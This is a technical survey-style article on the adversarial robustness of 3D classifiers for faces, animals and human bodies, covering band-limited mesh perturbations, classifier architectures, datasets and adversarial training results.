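# Adversarial robustness of 3D classifiers for faces, animals and human bodies

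## Deformable 3D shapes and the networks that classify them

A 3D shape classifier takes a scan or computer model of an object and returns a label, such as whose face it is, which animal it is or what pose a body is in. Its adversarial robustness is how well it keeps returning the right label when somebody alters the shape to make it fail. Researchers first encountered the problem in image recognition, where Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that deep neural networks can mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to notice. The standard example is an altered photograph of a panda that a network labels as a gibbon. Work on 3D data came several years later and dealt with rigid objects. Mariani, Cosmo and colleagues (2020) turned to deformable shapes in *Generating Adversarial Surfaces via Band-Limited Perturbations*, and believed they were the first to do so.

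Faces, horses and human bodies are deformable shapes, unlike tables, because they can change pose or expression and remain the same object. A network that recognises horses has to give the same answer for a standing horse and a galloping one, although nearly every point on the animal has moved. An attacker can hide a much smaller harmful movement within this legitimate motion.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it but a person would not. If an attacker reshapes a 3D cow until everyone sees a lion, a network that labels it "lion" is correct, so the change reveals no weakness in the network.

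### Attacks

An attacker's options depend first on access to the network. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can calculate how a small movement of any point would change the output, while a black-box attacker can only submit shapes and see the outputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) adds the term grey-box for partial knowledge. The distinction is not absolute, because an attacker without access can train a substitute network on the target's outputs, attack the substitute with full knowledge of it, and hope that the resulting shapes also fool the target.

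A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output a specific wrong label, such as "hippopotamus" for a cow. This is usually harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label.

Two white-box methods underlie much of the work on 3D shapes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) reverses the logic of training. In training, an optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. PGD leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Write X for the original coordinates of the shape, X′ for the altered ones and y for the true label. One round of the attack is

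X′ ← Π( X′ + α · sign ∇L(X′, y) ).

The gradient ∇L gives, for every coordinate of every point, the direction in which the loss grows. The attacker keeps only the sign and moves each coordinate by a fixed step α. The projection Π then pulls back any point that has moved more than a distance ε from its starting position. After a few dozen rounds, the attack has usually either succeeded or reached its iteration limit. The method keeps the change within ε but does not otherwise minimise it. Mariani and colleagues use this scheme under its older name, the iterative fast gradient sign method.

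The Carlini–Wagner attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, looks for the smallest change that works. It operates on the logits, the raw scores Z that a network produces just before it converts them to probabilities. For a target label t, define

h(X′) = (largest logit among the other labels) − Z_t.

This quantity is negative exactly when t has the top score. The attacker then minimises

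size of the change + c · max(h(X′), 0).

Suppose the logits are 5 for cow, 3 for lion and 1 for horse, and the target is lion. Then h = 5 − 3 = 2, and the second term pushes the shape towards "lion". Once the lion logit exceeds the cow logit, h drops below zero and the second term vanishes, leaving only the first term, which makes the change smaller. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms, and the attacker searches for the smallest c that still produces the wrong label. This search takes time. In Mariani and colleagues' implementation, targeted attacks of this type took several hundred iterations, compared with a few dozen for the untargeted sign method.

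Both methods need a measure of how much the shape has changed. When an attacker only moves points, every point has a known original, so the measure can be the overall length of the displacements (the L2 norm) or the largest single displacement (L∞). When an attacker adds or deletes points, the points no longer pair up one to one. Naderi and Bajić describe the usual substitutes, which match each point to its nearest neighbour in the other shape and then take the largest gap (Hausdorff distance) or add up the gaps (Chamfer distance). These measures poorly predict what a person notices on a surface. Jitter that is invisible in a point cloud looks like rough skin when the same points are rendered as a solid body.

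### Surfaces, bending and stretching

A mesh describes a surface by points, called vertices, joined into triangles. A point cloud is a set of points sampled from a surface, with no record of which are neighbours. Kamal, Kumar and Prabhakaran (2026), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Architectures for Point Cloud Classification and Segmentation*, call point clouds the format closest to what depth sensors and laser scanners produce, which accounts for much of their popularity. Hanocka, Hertz and colleagues (2018), in *MeshCNN*, use a camel whose leg joints nearly touch to illustrate what point clouds lose. The joints are close together in the point cloud, but the mesh shows that they are far apart along the surface.

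Bending a surface can change the straight-line distance between two points without changing the distance along the surface. For example, if a flat strip of paper 10 cm long is rolled into a half-cylinder, its ends are still 10 cm apart along the paper but only 6.4 cm apart in a straight line, which is the diameter of a circle whose half-circumference is 10 cm. Rolling the strip is an isometry, a deformation that preserves all distances measured along the surface. Properties that depend only on those distances are called intrinsic, while properties that depend on how the surface sits in space, such as the straight-line distance between the strip's ends, are called extrinsic.

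Mean curvature, the average of the strongest and weakest bending at a point, is also extrinsic because it is zero on the flat strip and about 0.16 per centimetre on the half-cylinder. Mariani and colleagues use it to estimate how noticeable an attack is. Their curvature distortion is the average absolute change in mean curvature at corresponding points, and it detects rough skin that the L2 norm can miss.

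Skin stretches when a knee bends or a face grins, so a change of pose is at best a near-isometry, one that changes distances along the surface a little. Two different people, or a horse and a cow, are further from isometric than one person in two poses. An identity classifier can use that difference if the variation between people is larger than the stretching within one person.

### The Laplace–Beltrami operator

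The Laplace–Beltrami operator describes these intrinsic properties numerically. Its eigenfunctions are the natural vibration patterns of a surface, and their eigenvalues order them from smooth to rapidly varying. If we ignore the strip's width and let x run from 0 to its length L, the operator is minus the second derivative. When the patterns must have zero slope at both ends (the Neumann condition), the eigenfunctions are cos(πjx/L) for j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, with eigenvalues (πj/L)². The pattern is constant for j = 0, makes half a wave along the strip for j = 1, and makes a whole wave for j = 2.

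For L = 10 cm, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.099, 0.395, 0.888 and so on, in cm⁻². This ordered list is the spectrum. Rolling the strip doesn't change the spectrum, because x measures distance along the paper. Stretching the strip to 11 cm lowers every eigenvalue after the first by about 17%.

Most of this carries over to a curved surface. The spectrum still starts at zero, with a constant pattern, and grows without limit. An isometry leaves it unchanged, and a near-isometry shifts it slightly. Any function on the surface is a sum of eigenfunctions, as in a Fourier series, and keeping only the first k of them gives a smooth approximation. Mariani and colleagues quote a theorem that the squared error of this approximation is at most ‖∇f‖²/λₖ₊₁, where ‖∇f‖² measures how quickly the function f varies and λₖ₊₁ is the first eigenvalue left out. No other orthogonal set of functions gives a better general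 bound. This is useful to attackers because a displacement of the surface consists of three functions on it, one per axis, so the first few eigenfunctions give deformations too smooth to attract attention.

A horse's surface has no simple formula like cos(πjx/L) for its patterns, so software has to solve for them numerically. On a mesh, it uses one weight per edge, calculated from the two angles opposite that edge, and one area per vertex. Edge lengths determine both the weights and the areas, so a bend that preserves edge lengths also preserves the computed spectrum. However, equal spectra do not prove that two surfaces are isometric, because some non-isometric shapes share a spectrum.

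### Five classifiers

The networks in the attack literature take different types of input. The input type determines which changes a network is invariant to by design and which it can only learn to tolerate.

*PointNet* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2016) takes only a list of point coordinates as input. It passes each point separately through the same small network, which turns the three coordinates into a long vector of features. It then keeps only the maximum of each feature over all points, and a few further layers convert these maxima into class scores. Because a maximum does not depend on order, the order of the points does not affect the scores, but rotating the shape can. A small sub-network, the T-net, estimates a matrix for bringing each input into a standard position, but this alignment is learned and is not guaranteed to be correct.

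Because the network takes the maximum of each feature over all points, at most K points determine the values of its K features. Qi and colleagues call these points the critical set and prove that deleting any others leaves the output unchanged. They present this as a source of robustness to missing and stray points. It does protect against random damage, but an attacker with white-box access can work out which points are critical.

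Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds*, argue that PointNet neglects the relations between neighbouring points. Their network, DGCNN, links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, computes features from the point's position and its offset to each neighbour, and takes the maximum over the neighbours. The next layer instead links points with similar features, so two distant table legs can become neighbours. Shifting the whole shape changes the positions but not the offsets, so Wang and colleagues claim only "partial" invariance to translation. The design has no built-in invariance to rotation. Bending a shape can also change the first set of links, because they are based on straight-line distance. A hand resting on a hip, for example, acquires neighbours on the hip.

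Chebyshev mesh networks take their filters from Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering*. The starting point is the graph Laplacian L, a matrix that records which vertices share an edge. Multiplying a signal by L once mixes each vertex with its direct neighbours, twice reaches the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. A filter is a weighted sum

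y = θ₀T₀(L̃)x + θ₁T₁(L̃)x + … + θ_{K−1}T_{K−1}(L̃)x,

where L̃ is L rescaled so that its eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, the weights θ are what the network learns, and the Chebyshev polynomials follow the rule Tₖ(x) = 2xTₖ₋₁(x) − Tₖ₋₂(x), with T₀ = 1 and T₁ = x. The rule gives the effect of a spectral filter without anyone having to compute an eigenvector. With K = 6, the usual choice for faces and animals, a filter reaches five edges away.

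The term "spectral" can be misleading here because this Laplacian records only how vertices are connected, not lengths or angles. In a face dataset where every mesh has the same vertices joined in the same way, the Laplacian is the same for a smile and a frown, and all the geometry enters through the raw x, y and z coordinates. The network is therefore sensitive to rotation, translation and bending. Some of Mariani and colleagues' attacks succeeded merely by moving the whole shape, so they had to add a penalty that held its centre in place.

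In *Universal Spectral Adversarial Attacks for Deformable Shapes*, Rampini, Pestarini and colleagues describe the layers of such a network for animals, which they call ChebyNet. It alternates four filter layers with three simplifications of the mesh, which reduce it from 3,889 vertices to 487. It then feeds 64 numbers per vertex, 31,168 in total, to a final layer in a fixed order. Renumbering the mesh's vertices would scramble that layer's input. PointNet has no such restriction, so Rampini and colleagues could test it on remeshed animals with only 30 to 50% of the original vertices, where it still scored 88.3%.

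MeshCNN, by Hanocka and colleagues, works on mesh edges and describes each by five numbers: the dihedral angle between its two triangles, the angle opposite the edge in each triangle, and the ratio of the edge's length to each triangle's height. All five are relative, so rotating, moving or uniformly scaling the shape changes none of them. Each convolution combines an edge with the four other edges of its two triangles. Pooling collapses the edges with the weakest features, which simplifies the mesh where detail matters least to the task. Four of the numbers are intrinsic because they depend only on lengths within a triangle. The dihedral angle is extrinsic, and rolling the paper strip changes it along every crease.

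*MeshWalker* (Lahav and Tal, 2020) classifies a mesh by taking random walks along its edges. At each step, a recurrent network receives the displacement from the previous vertex and combines it with a memory of the earlier steps. In one example, the top guesses for a camel after a very short walk from the neck were flamingo and hand, and camel became the top guess once the walk had crossed the hump. At test time, Lahav and Tal average the predictions of 32 walks, which raised accuracy on a benchmark of deformable shapes from 90.8% with one walk to 98.3%. Because the inputs are displacements, translating a shape does not affect the predictions. The network learns to tolerate rotation by training on randomly rotated copies. This seems to work thoroughly, since turning the test shapes about each axis in steps of 10° made no difference to the results.

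None of the five is invariant to isometry. MeshCNN comes closest, and even there one number in five changes when a limb bends.

### Newer architectures

Accuracy on rigid objects has improved little since 2018, when DGCNN reached 93.5% on ModelNet40, the standard benchmark of computer-aided design models of manufactured objects. *MS-Point* (2026) reports 94.3% with a transformer and 93.6% with DGCNN as the backbone. *Efficient RWKV-based Representation Learning for 3D Point Clouds* (2026) lists the 2025 network Mamba3D at 94.4%. Multi-view classifiers, which use images of the object from many sides and reuse networks trained on ordinary images, had already passed all of these results. Lahav and Tal list one at 97.3%.

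Kamal and colleagues attribute recent gains more to better training and larger models than to new architectural ideas. *Pointy* (2026) supports this view. It trained old and new networks under identical conditions, and PointNet reached 91.6% on ModelNet40, up from 89.2% in 2016, while the best transformer reached 90.6%. According to the paper, its plain training recipe may have held the transformers back. Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. Lahav and Tal found that leaving out five classes with overlapping labels, such as desk and table, raised MeshWalker's accuracy from 92.3% to 94.4%.

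SHREC11, the main classification benchmark for deformable shapes, no longer separates the good networks. In *Mixture of Mesh Experts with Random Walk Transformer Gating*, Belder and Tal (2026) trained a gate that picks which of three mesh networks to use for each shape. On the harder version of the benchmark, MeshCNN alone scored 91.0%, MeshWalker 97.1% and PD-MeshNet 99.1%, while the combination scored 100%. When clean accuracy is at its ceiling, it is a very poor guide to which network would hold up best under attack.

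Networks built on the Laplace–Beltrami operator itself are developing more actively. DiffusionNet, by Nicholas Sharp and colleagues, spreads features over the surface the way heat spreads through metal. *RigAnyFace* (2025), which applies it to faces, gives the basic step as (M + tL)⁻¹Mu, where u is the feature, t the diffusion time, M the matrix of vertex areas and L here the geometric Laplacian with its angle-based weights. M and L are both intrinsic, so the diffusion is too, and it depends little on how the surface is divided into triangles. *PoissonNet* (2025) lists DiffusionNet among the leading methods and aims to improve on it. *Mesh-Agnostic Refinement Models for Latent Space Encoding of 3D Human Body Shapes* (November 2026) still uses DiffusionNet as its backbone for human bodies.

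Shetty, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the year's strongest results in *Intrinsic and Triangulation-Agnostic Attention*. They put a transformer's attention mechanism on top of such a backbone and weighted each vertex by its share of the surface area. Their method outperformed PoissonNet, DiffusionNet and point-cloud transformers. They tested it on deforming characters, matching points between shapes and predicting surface descriptors, but not on classification.

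A network ignores isometries by design only if its inputs are intrinsic as well as its way of spreading features. *PoissonNet* spreads features intrinsically, but most of its experiments start from raw x, y and z coordinates and rely on randomly rotated training shapes to handle orientation.

### Datasets and what their labels mean

The experiments repeatedly use six datasets. Ranjan, Bolkart and colleagues recorded the CoMA faces at 60 frames a second (*Generating 3D faces using Convolutional Mesh Autoencoders*, 2018). SMAL is a parametric model of four-legged animals that can generate as many shapes and poses as researchers need. The face, animal and body splits below come from Mariani and colleagues.

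| Dataset | Contents | Size and split | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoMA | Faces, 5,023 vertices each | 20,466 meshes of 12 people making 12 extreme expressions; one unbroken tenth of each sequence for testing | Identity |
| SMAL | Synthetic animals, 3,889 vertices each | 480 training and 120 test meshes from five families (cats, dogs, horses, cattle, hippopotamuses) | Species |
| FAUST | Human bodies | Ten poses; eight people for training, two for testing | Pose |
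| SHREC'14 | Human bodies, used as point clouds | 400 scans of 40 people in ten poses; 32 people for training, eight for testing | Pose |
| SHREC11 | Mixed deformable shapes: camels, cats, hands, glasses | 30 classes of 20 meshes; 16 or 10 per class for training | Kind of object |
| ModelNet40 | Rigid manufactured objects | 9,843 training and 2,468 test models in 40 classes | Kind of object |

These datasets are small by the standards of image recognition, and some of the tests are easy. The CoMA test frames show the same people making the same expressions as the training frames, which helps explain why Rampini and colleagues' classifiers identified the person at least 99% of the time. (Mariani and colleagues count 13 people and 13 expressions; the table uses the figures from the dataset's makers.) The FAUST test uses only two bodies. The SHREC11 meshes are also coarse, with only 500 triangles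 each in the usual set-up, which *A 3D mesh convolution-based autoencoder for geometry compression* (2026) follows. That paper also uses Manifold40, a version of ModelNet40 rebuilt as closed surfaces, because many of the original models have gaps or loose parts that some mesh networks cannot process.

The last column of the table contains two kinds of label, and attacks on them should be interpreted differently. Deformation does not change identity or species. A person who frowns is still the same person, and a horse that lies down is still a horse, so if an attacker bends such a shape slightly and the predicted label changes, the network is wrong. Pose and expression labels, however, describe the deformation itself. Two of the poses in Mariani and colleagues' experiments, for example, are "wide step" and "standing". An attacker who draws the feet of a "wide step" body together gradually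 turns it into a standing one, and at some point "standing" becomes the correct answer. Before counting an attack on a pose classifier as successful, one therefore has to check that people still see the original pose. The same problem arises with the CoMA meshes if they are labelled by expression instead of by person.

The task also limits which invariances a designer can build into a classifier. A classifier that ignored every isometry would be guaranteed to resist any attack that only bends the surface, which is attractive for identifying individuals or species. It would be close to useless for classifying pose, because a body standing and the same body in mid-stride are nearly isometric and would give it almost the same input.

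## Smooth perturbations of faces, animals and bodies, and training against them

The attacks on point clouds that preceded the work of Mariani and colleagues move each point independently. On a mesh, this leaves visible jitter even when every movement is small, because people see a plain surface mostly through its shading, which depends on the direction each triangle faces. Suppose two neighbouring vertices on a flat patch are one edge length apart, and an attack pushes one outwards and the other inwards by a tenth of that length. The edge between them tilts by about 11°, enough to change the shading visibly. If the same rise and fall is spread over a half-wave twenty edges long, no edge tilts by more than 1°. The largest displacement is the same in both cases, so a cap on displacement does not distinguish a rough surface from a smooth bulge.

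### A displacement built from 40 patterns

The altered shape is X′ = X + V, where X lists the coordinates of the n vertices and V lists how far each vertex moves along each axis. An unrestricted attacker chooses all 3n numbers in V. Mariani and colleagues instead build V from the first k eigenfunctions of the original surface:

V = Φv, and therefore X′ = X + Φv.

Each of the k columns of Φ contains the values of one eigenfunction at the n vertices. The k × 3 matrix v contains one coefficient for each eigenfunction and axis. A displacement of this form is a band-limited perturbation, and k is its bandwidth.

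With k = 40, the attacker chooses 3k = 120 numbers. An attack that moves vertices freely must choose 15,069 coordinates for a CoMA face (5,023 vertices), 11,667 for a SMAL animal (3,889 vertices) and 20,670 for a FAUST body (6,890 vertices), which is roughly 100 to 170 times as many.

A displacement built from the first 40 patterns can turn a head or thicken a thigh, but it can't roughen the skin, because even the finest of them is too wide. Weyl's law, which is accurate only for large k, puts the k-th eigenvalue near 4πk divided by the surface area. Half a wave of the k-th pattern is then about ½√(π · area / k) wide. For an adult with 1.9 m² of skin, that is 39 cm at k = 10, 19 cm at k = 40 and 12 cm at k = 100.

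The restriction applies only to the displacement, so toes, ears and wrinkles, which are part of X, survive the attack. Smoothing X′ itself would wear them away. Mariani and colleagues criticize a concurrent point-cloud attack for this, writing that its smoothness penalty often rounds off sharp edges.

### The targeted attack

The targeted version adapts the Carlini–Wagner objective. For a target label t, with h defined as before, the attacker minimises over v

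D(X, X′) + c · max(h(X + Φv), 0).

The simplest choice for D is the length of the displacement, ‖Φv‖. In practice Mariani and colleagues use a sum over pairs of nearby vertices:

D = Σᵢ Σⱼ ( ‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖ − ‖X′ᵢ − X′ⱼ‖ )².

Here j runs over the vertices within three edges of vertex i, or over the nearest 1% of points if the input is a point cloud. This term penalizes changes in local distances, however far a region moves. If a forearm swings about the elbow, most neighbouring points on it stay the same distance apart, and only the pairs around the joint add to the penalty. Stretching the forearm changes distances along its whole length. The attack can therefore change an object's pose with little penalty, which suits objects that people expect to see in different poses.

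The pairwise term alone would not prevent jitter. If two vertices are at distance 1 on a flat patch, raising one of them by 0.1 lengthens the edge to √1.01 ≈ 1.005, a squared change of about 0.000025. Sliding the same vertex 0.1 along the edge gives a squared change of 0.01, four hundred times as large. The term therefore barely penalizes movement perpendicular to the surface, which is the movement that makes skin look rough, so the band limit has to exclude it.

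The pairwise term is zero when the whole shape shifts, and three of the 120 coefficients only shift the whole shape because the first eigenfunction is constant. Mariani and colleagues therefore needed the penalty that holds the shape's centre in place. That penalty does not restrict rotation, but they had trained the classifiers on randomly rotated shapes, which should make rotation less useful to an attacker.

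### The untargeted attack

The untargeted version starts with V = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. V ← V + α · sign ∇L(X′, y)
2. V ← Π( ΦΦᵀA V )
3. X′ ← X + V

The first step is the usual sign step, which moves every vertex independently and produces jitter, and the second step filters the jitter out. A is the diagonal matrix of vertex areas, and ΦᵀAV measures how much of each of the k eigenfunctions the displacement contains. Multiplying by Φ rebuilds the displacement from those amounts and drops everything else. Π then shortens any vertex displacement that exceeds ε. If k equals n, the filter drops nothing and the procedure reduces to the ordinary iterative sign method. Mariani and colleagues set α to 0.3 and ε to 3 times the median edge length.

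Π acts on each vertex separately after the filter, so a displacement that reaches the limit is no longer exactly band-limited. This may partly explain why the untargeted shapes are rougher than the targeted ones.

Mariani and colleagues also tried applying the sign step directly to the 120 coefficients, which requires no filter, but it didn't work. They attribute this to the sign step changing every coefficient by the same amount, although the coefficients don't contribute equally to the deformation. They also tried recomputing Φ and A as the shape changed, but this took considerably longer to run and brought no significant benefit.

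### Results against unsmoothed attacks

Mariani and colleagues attacked Chebyshev mesh networks with three filter layers on CoMA, SMAL and FAUST. They scaled the shapes to unit surface area and compared their smooth attacks, at k = 40, with the plain sign method and the plain Carlini–Wagner attack. Each cell below gives the plain attack first and the smooth attack second.

| Dataset and attack | Success rate | Average displacement (L2) | Curvature distortion |
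|---|---|---|---|
| CoMA, untargeted | 72% / 77% | 0.0087 / 0.0086 | 39.2 / 4.82 |
| CoMA, targeted | 89% / 94% | 0.0031 / 0.0085 | 9.95 / 3.30 |
| SMAL, untargeted | 100% / 100% | 0.058 / 0.077 | 23.4 / 13.9 |
| SMAL, targeted | 100% / 100% | 0.015 / 0.036 | 5.05 / 2.51 |
| FAUST, untargeted | 100% / 88.8% | 0.058 / 0.039 | 28.0 / 10.3 |
| FAUST, targeted | 63.8% / 100% | 0.043 / 0.062 | 21.6 / 3.05 |

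The smooth attack distorted curvature less than the plain attack in all six comparisons, by factors ranging from 1.7 for untargeted attacks on animals to 8 for untargeted attacks on faces. However, it usually needed larger displacements. This was true of all three targeted attacks, and on faces the displacement was nearly three times as large. The case for preferring the smooth attack therefore rests on curvature distortion being closer than displacement to what people notice.

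On FAUST, the smooth untargeted attack failed on about one attempt in nine, while the plain attack always succeeded. A drop like this would be expected, because the filter removes rough displacements, including some within the limit ε that cause misclassification.

In the targeted attacks on FAUST, the smooth attack succeeded 100% of the time and the plain attack 63.8%. Every band-limited displacement was also available to the plain attack, so with a perfect search it would have succeeded at least as often as the smooth one. The gap must therefore come from the search. With 20,670 unknowns, and perhaps with settings that suited the smooth attack's smaller problem, the optimiser failed to find solutions that existed. The table shows that the smaller problem was easier to solve in practice, not that bodies resist rough perturbations better than smooth ones.

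The displacements on bodies are also large for a perturbation. If the L2 figure of 0.062 is an average distance per vertex on a body of unit area, as Mariani and colleagues define it, then it corresponds to about 8.5 cm on an adult with 1.9 m² of skin. A shift that large amounts to a change of pose, so a pose classifier's original label may no longer apply. Mariani and colleagues acknowledge that a viewer may notice the deformation when the original is shown alongside, and they ask readers to judge each altered shape in isolation. They offer pictures and curvature figures in support, but no test with human observers.

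Two later comparisons make the attack look weak, but both depend on the choice of measure. *Random Walks for Adversarial Meshes* (Belder, Yefet and colleagues, 2022) lists an L2 distortion of 0.077 for the attack on SMAL and 0.036 for its own method, both with a 100% success rate. The 0.077 matches the figure for the untargeted version of the attack, which does not minimise displacement. The targeted version had already reached 0.036.

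Kang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TPAM*, re-implemented the attack from its description and ran it against MeshWalker on SHREC11, with the same L2 limit of 0.02 for every method. The attack was the weakest of the six tested, lowering accuracy from 99.2% to 75.8%, while their own attack lowered it to 16.7%. An L2 limit is poorly suited to testing a method that accepts larger displacements in exchange for smoothness. Still, the result is evidence against any claim that smooth perturbations are the most efficient way to fool a mesh network. Kang and colleagues' attack instead concentrates changes where the surface is already intricate, because people notice them less there than on flat areas.

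Mariani and colleagues also attacked PointNet on the SHREC'14 bodies, but they report only pictures, not success rates. For point clouds, the software joins each point to its neighbours with a local triangulation and uses this to compute the eigenfunctions. The plain Carlini–Wagner attack shifted a few scattered points sharply, while the band-limited attack deformed the body smoothly. An earlier method that penalises changes in mean curvature did better than plain Carlini–Wagner but still damaged hands, noses and toes. In one example, they sampled the same body at about 7,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 500 points, and the attack produced a consistent deformation each time, as it should if the method is defined on the underlying surface.

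### Bandwidth, body parts and failures

To choose k, Mariani and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on all of CoMA and SMAL with random targets and bandwidths up to 100. Larger bandwidths fooled the classifiers more often and distorted curvature more, but they reduced the average displacement, because a rough perturbation can succeed by moving a few vertices, while a smooth one must also move the surrounding region. In the one case illustrated, k = 10 was too restrictive to change the label, and k = 100 changed it but left a misshapen head and elongated fingers. They chose k = 40 as a compromise.

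The perturbations tended to concentrate on recognisable body parts. In one set of three poses, much of the change was a turn of the head. Mariani and colleagues call this surprising, since neither the classifier nor the attack was given any information about heads or limbs. Smoothness may partly explain it, because with half-waves of roughly 19 cm on a body, a localised change will be about as large as a head or a forearm.

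The band limit can't be the whole explanation, because similar patterns appear without one. In *Towards Robust 3D Pose Transfer with Adversarial Learning*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) used plain gradient steps to attack networks that copy a pose from one body to another. Most of the perturbation fell on parts such as knees, elbows and feet. Those parts differ most between poses, so a network that has learned to extract pose is probably most sensitive there. Both papers base their observations on examples, and neither measures how often the pattern occurs.

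A smooth perturbation can still produce an implausible animal or person. Mariani and colleagues show two failures in which the displacement is smooth and the label changes, but the shape looks unnatural. The eigenfunctions do not encode anatomy, and the objective does not rule out a swollen limb if the swelling is gradual. They suggest that scaling the displacement by the inverse of the local curvature, or steering it along the directions in which the surface bends, might help. They also exclude rigid objects, such as tables, from the method's scope because people do not expect them to bend.

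An attack can also aim for a large, visible and plausible deformation. *AutoFFS* (2026), a system for planning facial feminisation surgery, runs a targeted attack on several classifiers at once and uses the resulting deformation as a guide. It moves the control points of a deformation grid and penalises rapid variation, whereas the band-limited attack excludes it. The loss concentrates on whichever classifier is furthest from predicting the target class, which should make the attack less likely to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one network.

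### A network that generates the perturbation

The band-limited attack solves a new optimisation problem for every shape. A network that produced the coefficients in one pass would be much faster. Ben-Shlomo and Men tried to build such a network in *Generating Band-Limited Adversarial Surfaces Using Neural Networks* (2021), an undergraduate project at the Technion in Israel.

Ben-Shlomo and Men's generator is a modified PointNet that takes a body and outputs the table v. The software multiplies v by Φ, adds the result to the body and passes the perturbed body to a separate, pretrained PointNet classifier. The generator's training loss combines the misclassification term with a penalty for changing the shape, and a single constant c balances the two for every body. They had trained the classifier on shifted and rotated bodies so that the generator could not succeed by moving the whole shape.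 They used 70 FAUST meshes for training, 15 for validation and 15 for testing, and the classifier scored 87% on the test meshes.

The generator learned to fool the classifier on about 80% of the training bodies but did not generalise to the validation or test bodies. Some versions reached about 50% on the validation set, but with shapes too distorted to count as meaningful attacks. In the best version, curvature distortion was 3.5 to 4.0, not far above Mariani and colleagues' 3.05, but L2 displacement was 0.15 to 0.17, more than twice their 0.062. The search for good settings took more than 7,000 runs.

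Seventy meshes are very few for this task, and the output format may have made it harder. If φ is an eigenfunction, so is −φ, and the software may return either, so a coefficient that pushes one person's chest outwards can push another's inwards. The generator receives the coordinates but not the eigenfunctions, so it could memorise what each coefficient does to the training bodies without learning a rule for new ones. Ben-Shlomo and Men do not test this explanation. A second design avoided the sign problem by outputting V directly, but it gave spiky surfaces with curvature distortions between about 10 and 31.

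Their experiments also show that L2 can be a very misleading measure of how distorted a shape looks. Adding an L2 penalty to the first design reduced the displacement on the training bodies from 0.156 to 0.113 but raised the curvature distortion from 4.0 to 26.5, and the bodies looked much worse. This generator was still band-limited, so restricting a displacement to smooth patterns does not by itself keep curvature distortion low.

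Mariani and colleagues left open whether an attack could transfer from one surface to another without a map between their points. Rampini and colleagues took a different approach to this question, using universal perturbations.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the attack to improve the classifier. For each training shape X with true label y, Mariani and colleagues generated an adversarial shape X′ and added it to the training set with the label y. They recommend untargeted attacks because they are much faster than targeted ones. They then ran the targeted attack again on the retrained networks. Each table cell gives the value before and after retraining.

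| Dataset | Targeted success | Average displacement (L2) | Curvature distortion | Accuracy on unaltered shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMA | 94% → 80% | 0.0085 → 0.014 | 3.30 → 4.36 | 96.6% → 99.3% |
| SMAL | 100% → 87.5% | 0.036 → 0.077 | 2.51 → 6.21 | 98.2% → 99.5% |
| FAUST | 100% → 96.6% | 0.060 → 0.045 | 3.05 → 3.18 | 90.1% → 94.2% |

Mariani and colleagues conclude that training on their examples improves both robustness and accuracy. The evidence of greater robustness is fairly good for animals, where the attacker had to move the surface about twice as far and distort its curvature two and a half times as much after retraining. Faces show a similar but smaller change. The attack still succeeded in seven cases out of eight on animals and four out of five on faces, so retraining made attacks harder but did not come close to preventing them.

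The size of the perturbation is more informative here than the success rate. The targeted objective penalises large changes but sets no upper limit on them, so a failure means the search did not find a solution with 40 patterns in the time allowed. A longer search, or one with a larger bandwidth, might find one.

The evidence for robustness on FAUST is very thin. The test set contains 20 meshes, showing two people in ten poses each. If each mesh had faced one attack, a single failure would have reduced the attack success rate to 95%, so 96.6% must come from more than 20 attacks on the same two bodies, perhaps with different target poses. One failure in 29 attacks would produce that figure. Meanwhile, the average displacement fell by a quarter, so the retrained network was easier to fool by that measure. Leaving failed attacks out of the average could hardly explain the fall, because the missing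 3.4% would have needed displacements about eight times the usual size.

*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) shows, in theory and in image experiments, that adversarial training can increase errors under attack when the training set is small, even where it helps with a large one. One of its examples uses subsets of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, and an attack that covers a 2 × 2 patch of pixels. In the mesh experiments, the benefit was weakest on FAUST, which had 80 training meshes, against 480 for SMAL and many thousands for CoMA. The parallel is suggestive at best, since the image attacks differ from smooth deformations and classifying pose is a different task from classifying identity or species.

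Data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training examples, is a more ordinary explanation than robustness for the rise in accuracy on unaltered shapes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that with little data, adversarial training acts much like data augmentation and can help a classifier generalise, but with enough data it lowers ordinary accuracy. In one of its experiments, on a linear classifier of handwritten digits, accuracy under attack rose from 15% to 75% while ordinary accuracy fell from 92% to 70%.

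On meshes, adversarial training seems to act more like data augmentation. It improves accuracy on unaltered shapes and modestly improves accuracy under attack, and a small set of deformable objects lacks the extra poses and body shapes that the perturbed examples could add. Mariani and colleagues don't report results for a third set of classifiers trained on random smooth deformations of the same size, which would have shown how much the adversarial search itself contributed.

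They also do not report how well the retrained networks resist other attacks. Such tests matter because the added shapes all differ from their originals by smooth displacements. For a CoMA face, 40 eigenfunctions span 120 of the 15,069 independent directions in which the mesh can change. Training can make the network less sensitive in those 120 directions but leave it vulnerable in the other 14,949, which include every kind of jitter. An attacker who knew of the defence could raise k, or drop the band limit if no one would inspect the surface.

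Research on point clouds gives some reason to expect this problem. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) finds that existing defences have difficulty with types of attack they were not built for, and that training on a mixture of attack types helps considerably. A comparable mixture for deformable meshes would need at least smooth and rough perturbations.

### Adversarial training since 2020

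The largest later experiment on human bodies concerns pose transfer, where the output is a new mesh instead of a label. Chen and colleagues trained on 6,400 meshes made from 16 synthetic bodies in 400 poses. Because there is no wrong label to aim for, their attack moves the input in whichever direction increases the distance between the network's output and the correct mesh. They train only on clean bodies for the first 200 of 400 passes through the data, because they expect adversarial ones to be unhelpful while the outputs are still poor. After that, they keep generating new adversarial bodies as the network changes.

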